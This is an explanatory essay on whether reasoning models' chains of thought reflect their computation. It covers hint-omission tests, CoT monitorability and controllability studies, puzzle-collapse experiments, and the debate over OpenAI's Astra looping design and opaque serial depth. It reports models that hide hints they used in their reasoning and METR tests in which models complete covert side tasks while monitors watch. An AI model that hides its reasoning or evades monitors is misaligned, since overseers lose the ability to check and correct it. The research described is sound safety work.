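The answer can depend on a chain of thought without depending on every step in it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested steps one at a time by slightly changing the numbers in them. After each original or altered step, they made the model answer at once and measured the probability of the answer it had originally reached. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

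$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.30)/2, or 0.155. The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this standard, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. An updated version of the paper added these recent open-weight models, but the study didn't cover the leading closed products. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps reduced its accuracy only slightly, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

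Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains of thought. In their results, the average length of its reasoning fell by one-third, from 732 tokens to 488, although they describe this as a 66% cut. They report no loss of accuracy.

A step with a low score may still have been part of the model's reasoning. A check that confirms an earlier result can score low because it leaves the answer unchanged. And because the method has the model answer straight after each step, it can miss a step that affects the answer only through what the model writes later. But steps with high and low scores were mixed in the same chains of thought. Even passages where the model seemed to check its work could have almost no effect on the answer, so a reader can't tell from the wording which steps the answer depended on.

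### Does the text describe the computation?

Even if every written step affected the answer, the text could still leave out something that affected it more. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions by planting hints in questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends their method. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

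Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial product, mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that is also a product, did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young ran the test on 12 models and model versions, including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the model's family and training method predicted them better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't apply to reasoning models in general. The rates are also imprecise, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall results as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

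Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers, whose study Young summarises, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also rationalise their answers after the fact on ordinary prompts with no misleading cue.

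Other evidence suggests that written reasoning can reflect how a model reached its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than other language models do. Brauer and colleagues found more direct evidence in the internal states of DeepSeek V3. When the model wrote out its steps for the systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal states just before it wrote that value down. When dots replaced the written steps, the same values were spread across the positions of the dots. On this simple task, the written steps followed the computation closely.

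### Why an incomplete record can still be informative

A model still has access to the question when it writes its answer, so a hint in the question can change the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that an early experiment with biased prompts already ruled out the idea that the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. Other influences may still pass through the chain of thought, where people can read them.

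METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that developers may not need the chain of thought to be a complete account of a model's reasoning, as long as it contains enough information to monitor the model in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a tool for tasks that need memory or planning. Similarly, a cook's shopping list is a good guide to what will be for dinner, even though it doesn't explain why the cook chose the dish.

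Even if a model's chain of thought rarely mentions hints, a statement that a hint determined the answer can be strong evidence that it did, while the absence of such a statement shows very little. Suppose a hint determines 500 of a model's 1,000 answers. The chain of thought credits the hint in 25% of those cases and wrongly credits it in 1% of the other 500. The hint is then credited for 130 answers, and it determined 125 of them, or 96%. It also determined 375, or 43%, of the 870 answers for which it isn't credited.

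### How much does reading the text help?

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. Unlike faithfulness, it doesn't require the text to match the computation in detail. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of it. A second model usually acts as the monitor. Some evaluations change one thing in the model's surroundings and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

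OpenAI's main score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, while one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. The models tested included two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. But monitorability was very low in one test about telling users what they want to hear.

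OpenAI was testing its own models, so results from outside are valuable. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gave models an ordinary software task and a second task to complete without attracting attention. A monitor that knew only about the ordinary task then examined the record. METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger it. When GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, completed the second task, monitors caught it 52% of the time without its chain of thought and 80% of the time with it. (The article's introduction gives the increase as more than 50 percentage points, but the true difference is 28 points. The rate rose by about 54% relative to where it started, which may be what METR meant.)

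The experiment was small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR had not trained or prompted the models to be as discreet as possible. A model trained to be discreet might have been harder to catch. Testers also have to label each run correctly before they can score a monitor. The post *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open problem* argues that the rules of thumb they use for labelling lead to errors.

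Careful reading may also miss information in the written reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues created nine tasks, such as predicting what a model will do next. GPT-5.2 read the chains of thought and fell short on these tasks when the cases were unlike its examples. Simple statistical methods, some using word counts from the text and others the studied model's internal states, often did better.

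### Can models control what they write?

A chain of thought would be poor evidence if models could easily shape it to suit an observer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measures this ability, called controllability, using more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with a harmless instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The leading models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models' reasoning often included statements that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it.

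The same models follow instructions about their final answers much better than instructions about their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the conference paper on these tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions to avoid certain words while reasoning. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. One small open-weight model's control score fell to less than a tenth of its original value during reinforcement learning.

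OpenAI considers the low scores reassuring, and they are evidence against the idea that current models routinely tailor their reasoning to an audience. But an instruction to use lowercase letters is an imperfect substitute for a real motive to hide something. The scores may be low because training teaches models to follow instructions in their answers but not in their reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know why controllability is low or whether it will stay low. Low controllability also doesn't guarantee that a chain of thought is complete. A model that can't suppress a word on request may still leave out a hint it used, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did.

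### What changes when outsiders see only a summary?

Most of these experiments used raw chains of thought, but customers of the leading closed models see at most a summary, which another model may have written. The summary is informative about the computation only if it reflects the chain of thought well and the chain of thought reflects the computation well. If a model mentions a hint in 60% of the cases where the hint mattered, and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions, the customer will read about the hint in only 42% of the cases where it mattered. When a summary doesn't mention the hint, the customer can't tell whether the reasoning model or the summarising model left it out.

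A summary could also make the reasoning look better than it was by leaving out dead ends or adding a connection that the original lacked. Only the developer can check for this, by comparing the summary with the original.

METR's experiment gives a hint of how much information a summary can lose. Seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning improved monitors' detection much less than seeing GPT-5's, and METR had only summaries for the Claude model. METR offers another possible explanation, that monitors caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 very often even without its reasoning. Giving the same monitors both the raw text and the summary of the same runs would distinguish between the two explanations.

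A model's final answer gives less evidence of how the model reached it than the written reasoning does. In Young's tests, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Similarly, when OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about what they had done, the replies helped monitors less than the preceding chains of thought.

Outsiders also can't run several of the experiments on a closed model whose chain of thought is hidden. They can plant a hint in a question and measure how often the answer changes, which tests a claim about behaviour. But they can't alter a step in the reasoning, delete the least important half or swap in the reasoning from another question. The restriction affects rival developers too. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other companies, it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a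 small DeepSeek model, all of which provide their full chains of thought.

A summary may still persuade people to accept a model's answer. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study by members of their group in which participants couldn't check a model's answers themselves. Showing them either the chain of thought or a summary of it made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

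## Do findings from open or older models apply to the newest products?

Most of the experiments on written reasoning used open-weight models or products that newer ones have replaced. The best-known of these is the Apple study that Bubeck dismissed. Its critics say the tests were unfair, while Bubeck says the models had a fault that newer ones don't have.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps and whose solutions a program could check move by move. They chose four puzzles:

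| Puzzle | Task | Length of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | At least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | At least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too | Roughly proportional to *n* |
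| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed product, with its reasoning on and off. They also compared the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They chose these models because the researchers could read their full chains of thought. Other tests used OpenAI's closed o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The conference version added another open-weight pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

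On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, every model scored close to zero, which the team called a "complete accuracy collapse". In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most of their token allowance was unused.

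Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt, expecting this to make the task much easier. For Tower of Hanoi, the method is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Critics suggested that supplying this famous method added nothing because the models already knew it. The team replied that supplying a method for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, hadn't helped either. But that method is a trial-and-error search, which tries each legal move and backs up from dead ends. A model following it would still have had to find the solution. Only the Tower of Hanoi test shows models failing to carry out a prescribed series of steps.

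### Length and difficulty

With 10 disks, the shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi has 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 moves, but each move is easy to find. Every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Adding an eleventh disk makes the solution about twice as long but doesn't make any move harder to find.

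Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability *p*, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of a perfect solution is

$$P(\text{perfect}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

The table gives this chance for two values of *p*, along with the length of the answer at about 10 tokens per move:

| Disks | Minimum moves | Tokens in the answer | Perfect solutions if *p* = 99% | Perfect solutions if *p* = 99.9% |
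|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Under 0.001% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Under 0.001% | 0.03% |

On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, a model with *p* = 99.9% would seem to collapse between 8 and 12 disks, even though it is just as good at each move with 12 disks as with 8. A steep fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model stopped reasoning at a certain level of difficulty.

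A constant error rate can't explain all of Apple's results, though. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move in any long puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It also solved the 31-move, five-disk puzzle almost every time, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of River Crossing, but only the developers can check that.

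### Objections, replies and reruns

Within days of the study's release, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that Apple had mistaken limits on answer length for limits on reasoning. At 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution doesn't fit within the 64,000-token limit. Apple has since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from its results. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where a solution needs only about 2,550 tokens.

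Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were cutting long answers short. In one rerun, a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues had a good reply: the first wrong move usually came at around move 100 with 10 disks and around move 40 with eight. A model that only stopped early would leave moves out, but the ones it wrote would be correct.

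Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits explain the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, so that no answer was long. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, in 10 trials at each size. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. Output limits therefore don't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures, though they may explain some failures by other models on very long answers.

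Random sampling wasn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine.

Lawsen was right about a more embarrassing problem. Apple had counted the models' failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across. The current version of the paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists, so the correction doesn't change their finding about those models.

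Not all reasoning models fail at three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same year, had little trouble with puzzles using a two-person boat, the size Apple had used for three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs.

Lawsen also objected to the scoring, which treats one wrong move in a thousand the same as no progress. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens each, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself. The two tests measure different abilities. Failure to carry out the steps may not matter to a customer who can run the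 program, but it should matter to someone who relies on the model to follow a long procedure without running code.

### Models after GPT-5.5

Nobody appears to have tested Bubeck's claim about models from GPT-5.5 onwards by giving them Apple's puzzles. In the nearest rerun, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping, to six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. All six models came before GPT-5.5, so these results don't contradict Bubeck's claim.

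Utsho and colleagues also draw a weak conclusion from the shape of the curve. They expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But in the same paper they explain that small errors at each step would cause a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves doubles with each added disk. An abrupt fall is therefore consistent with both hypotheses.

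*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides better evidence on recent models, using a different task. It tests whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 can find the next part of a hidden logical rule made of many small parts. Each part depends on three of 12 variables, so there are 220 possibilities for the next one. The model receives the parts found so far and 32 examples of what the rule does. It must work out how the known parts affect each example, cancel those effects, and find the part that explains what remains. The answer is only a few numbers long, so output limits can't explain a failure.

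| Known parts | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors prevented four further attempts by Sol.) Without tools, both models were close to random guessing at 255 parts. Small Qwen models failed in the same way with far fewer parts, and the best of them was near chance by 31.

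The experiment also resembles Apple's test in which models were given the algorithm. Koplow and colleagues let two Qwen models solve a problem by writing and running a program, then gave them the next problem with the program still in view but no way to run it. The larger model's accuracy was 0.4%, so having the right procedure in view hardly helped when it had to do the calculation itself.

These results refute the broad idea that models since GPT-5.5 no longer collapse on long step-by-step problems when they work without tools, though they don't refute Bubeck's narrower claim about Apple's puzzles. They also suggest how Bubeck and the critics could both be reporting their experience accurately, since people using a product that can run code may never see the failure.

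A laboratory could settle the narrow claim fairly cheaply. It would give Apple's prompts to GPT-5.5 and a current model, using the same simulators and only solvable puzzles, once with tools off and once with tools on. It would also run DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are still available, to check that the set-up reproduces the 2025 failures. Starting Tower of Hanoi from unusual positions would make a memorised list of moves useless. The laboratory could also borrow a method from *LEAD* (2026), which gives the model an optimal strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and has it write out the position after every move. This distinguishes choosing a wrong move from losing track of the pieces.

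Apple's 25 attempts per size would be too few to show that the problem has gone. A model that succeeds 25 times out of 25 could still have a true failure rate of about 11%, compared with about 3% after 100 successes out of 100. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, writing out 100 ten-disk solutions would cost about $51, plus the charge for hidden reasoning. Tower of Hanoi solutions soon become too long, because Astra can write only 128,000 tokens, enough for 13 disks but not 14. Checker Jumping solutions grow more slowly, reaching 2,600 moves for 50 checkers of each colour, so the laboratory could make that puzzle harder in smaller steps.

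If the newer models passed, Bubeck would be right about their behaviour, though not necessarily about the training quirk.

### What a newer model's success would refute

If GPT-5.5 solved every puzzle in Apple's study, that would refute the claim that reasoning models cannot solve nine-disk puzzles, since one reliable exception is enough. It would not change the finding that DeepSeek-R1 failed at nine disks in 2025, or refute a claim about why such models fail.

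One hypothesis is that models make small, unavoidable errors that add up over a long task. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves would solve about 36% of ten-disk puzzles. A new version that makes only one error in 100,000 moves would solve 99% of them, so the problem might seem to have disappeared. But it would solve only about 27% of 17-disk puzzles, which take 131,071 moves. The hypothesis predicts that better models will still fail, but on longer tasks. A model whose accuracy stays level as the task keeps growing would refute it.

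Kambhampati reads the Apple study similarly. He told Quanta Magazine that it had exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that the limit seems to be further out in newer models. This is sensible, but it would be a stronger reading if he could predict the horizon of an untested model.

Gary Marcus drew a wider conclusion in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that even the latest reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", meaning that they don't reason reliably about problems unlike their training data. Tower of Hanoi is an odd example of such a problem because it is common in textbooks, though very long lists of moves may well be rare in training data.

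### What carries a finding from one model to another

Findings from an old model are more likely to apply to a new one when the two have a similar architecture and training method. Apple's sample was reasonably varied, with open and closed models from four developers, including one trained to imitate another model's reasoning. All of them wrote text before answering, and all failed on long puzzles. But if a new product did more of its computation between written tokens, for example through recurrent depth, a limit on the older design might not apply to it.

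The effect should also persist across model sizes and generations, and preferably across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't share the weakness Apple found on River Crossing with three pairs, but the decline on long problems has also appeared on other tasks. Tal Linzen's laboratory found it in *RELIC* (2025), a test in which a model receives the rules of an invented language and decides whether a string of symbols obeys them. The answer is yes or no, so the decline can't be blamed on having to write a long answer. Some models were very accurate when there were few rules, but every model was at or below chance as the number of rules for combining symbols approached 500. Accuracy also fell as the strings grew longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) describes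 a similar decline on other formal languages, where longer chains of thought did not reliably help.

Persistence alone can mislead, because several generations of models can share a fault that the next one corrects. A proposed cause helps if it makes predictions that could fail. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer one as an alternative to the "collapse of reasoning". In their account, the attention step never picks out exactly the right earlier tokens. The resulting errors build up over the text, and once they pass a threshold the model writes a wrong token. From this they derive a formula for accuracy, *a*, on a repetitive task of length *c*. It has two parameters, *r*, which reflects the amount of noise per token, and *q*, roughly the number of plausible wrong directions. When *q* is 2, the formula becomes

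$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The curve stays almost flat and then drops steeply, although nothing special happens to the model at any point.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, such as reversing a list. The formula fitted most of the results very well, but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. The curve had the same shape across models, but with different values of *r* and *q*. A researcher could therefore predict that a new model will follow the same kind of curve, measure its accuracy at a few lengths, and check the prediction at greater lengths. A good fit would still be indirect evidence about the mechanism, because other causes might produce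 a similar curve. Researchers could look for the growing errors directly in DeepSeek-R1's internal states.

### When one success proves too little

People who defend the models can make the opposite mistake and treat one success as proof of a general method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with 100 pairs, but with a four-person boat this takes only a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout. The model had not mastered River Crossing in general. The hardest puzzle for it had only five pairs and a three-person boat, where this routine doesn't work.

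A model can succeed with a mistaken or partial idea of the problem. When ARC Prize reviewed how Claude Opus 4.7 played its puzzle games, it found that the model had completed the first level of one game, which has a short solution, without fully understanding how the game worked.

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for this kind of success in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They tested o3 and other models on ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each isolate a simple concept. A model sees a few grids before and after a change and has to make the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle the change is to remove the top and bottom objects. A person who understands this rule can apply it to objects of any size, shape or colour. But if the top and bottom objects happened to be the smallest, a model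 could get the right answer by removing the smallest objects.

The researchers therefore asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did and relied more on such shortcuts. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often stated the right rule and then applied it badly. Accuracy alone would have overstated the models' abilities with text and understated them with images. However, the rule a model states may not be the one it used. The study's results for o3 also don't automatically apply to later models, for the same reasons that Apple's don't.

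Solving a disguised problem is stronger evidence of a general method. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro solved block-stacking problems and still did well when the researchers rewrote them so they no longer resembled block-stacking. The researchers took this as a strong sign of "genuine topological reasoning", meaning reasoning about how the parts of the problem connect. The result makes it unlikely that the model depended on familiar wording, but it doesn't show that the same method would work on River Crossing.

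Researchers can also design new cases in which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In the example of the top and bottom objects, they would put the smallest object in the middle of the grid. If a model removes that object, it has used the wrong rule. Researchers can tell this from the answer alone, even if the model is closed and its reasoning is hidden.

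## Can outsiders work out how a closed model is built?

A well-chosen puzzle can show that a model used the wrong rule. It reveals much less about how engineers built the model, because different designs can give the same answers. Outsiders have been trying to work out the designs of closed reasoning models since OpenAI released its first one in 2024. So far, they have usually learned more from staff statements and open models than from testing the products.

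### o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it disclosed little more than that the model had learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning. Outsiders proposed several designs. In the simplest, OpenAI rewarded correct final answers, and the trained model wrote a single chain of thought from start to finish. Others suspected that a second model scored each step. The most elaborate guess was a tree search, in which the system writes many partial chains of thought, scores them and continues the best ones, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores possible moves in chess.

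In December 2024, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. He guessed, making clear that he was speculating, that o3 searched over possible chains of thought, perhaps guided by an evaluator model. He compared this to AlphaZero's search. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said o3 came from more of the same training.

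The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. If an ordinary language model writes 1,024 separate answers and other software picks the most common one, the deployed system does a simple kind of search even though the model doesn't. ARC Prize knew how many answers OpenAI's system sampled but not how it combined them.

DeepSeek-R1 arrived a month later and roughly matched o1 on mathematics tests. DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct final answers, and its researchers reported that their attempts at step-by-step scoring and tree search had failed. This showed that a company could build such a model without either technique, but OpenAI might still have made them work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, provided better evidence when he said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, though he didn't say which ones.

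### How much computation?

Outsiders also estimate how much computation developers use to train their models. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion such parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need about 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If an outsider guesses twice the true value for both, the estimate comes out four times too high.

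Outsiders can also try to estimate the amount of computation used in training from the hardware. Raschka reports that Nvidia's chief executive mentioned about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in connection with Astra's training. But they would also need to know how long the chips ran and how much of their capacity OpenAI used.

In December 2026 Kaplan provided a rare check on such estimates when he wrote that public figures for the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures either, but if he is right, the estimators may have shared a mistaken assumption, since their errors were mostly in the same direction. For example, they may have assumed that a much better model must have needed much more computation, whereas Kaplan attributes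 most recent progress to better algorithms.

### The report about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. About two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved the model and that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their "thinking". The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping, which runs each token through the same layers more than once.

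According to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared OpenAI's approach to one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, and reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

Kahn (2026) collected some of the reactions in Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

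Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring chains of thought was becoming harder, but for "reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

This reply neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses looping. Kahn writes that Pachocki and his colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design, which would confirm that Astra uses it, but none of the statements he quotes from Pachocki do. Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. OpenAI's system card, published on the day of the release, doesn't describe the architecture, and Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days later, doesn't mention looping. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but points out that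 a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's depth either, so "within a factor of two" is a range around an unknown number. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Astra could apply anywhere from 60 to 240 layers to each token. A total of 240 could come from 240 different layers, 120 layers run twice or 60 layers run four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops, but a model with no loops would also fit the range.

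### How looping works

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model, uses looping, which means it runs its 22 layers twice. Raschka counts 44 steps, with layer 1 performing both the 1st and the 23rd, but the model stores weights for only 22 layers. The second pass starts from the first pass's results, so it doesn't repeat the same calculations.

Looping saves the memory that another 22 blocks would take up, but the model still does about as much computation as one with 44 different blocks. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only a small further improvement and made training slower and less stable.

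Kahn writes that studies have found looped models matching ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT* (2026), which Raschka summarises, found a much smaller saving in a stricter comparison, where looped and ordinary models had about the same computation per token, total parameters and working memory. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

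A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and OpenAI read Astra's in its safety tests. Fortune's article also gives the mistaken impression that a looped model's final answer is its only readable output. Looping lets the model do more computation before each token, so it may need to write fewer intermediate steps.

### Opaque serial depth

Safety researchers care about this extra computation because it could weaken the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that long reasoning has to pass through the written text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this argument into a measurement called opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through something a human can read.

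Researchers calculate the depth by breaking the model down into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and finding the longest path between readable points, which are normally the tokens. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the totals. Adding 1,024 numbers the same way takes only 10 steps.

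The smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (one step), adds the results (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output takes three more steps, one for multiplying and two for adding. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

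Programmers can often write the same calculation in a longer or shorter way, so the formal definition uses the shallowest version:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

Here *f* is the function that the model computes between readable points, *C* is any circuit of reasonable size that computes it, and *P* is a path through that circuit. The size limit excludes a giant table of ready-made answers, which would be shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but the depth of any working circuit is an upper limit on the minimum depth. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, these upper limits range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

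Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a version of the measure for companies to use. For an ordinary transformer, it gives roughly

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17)$$

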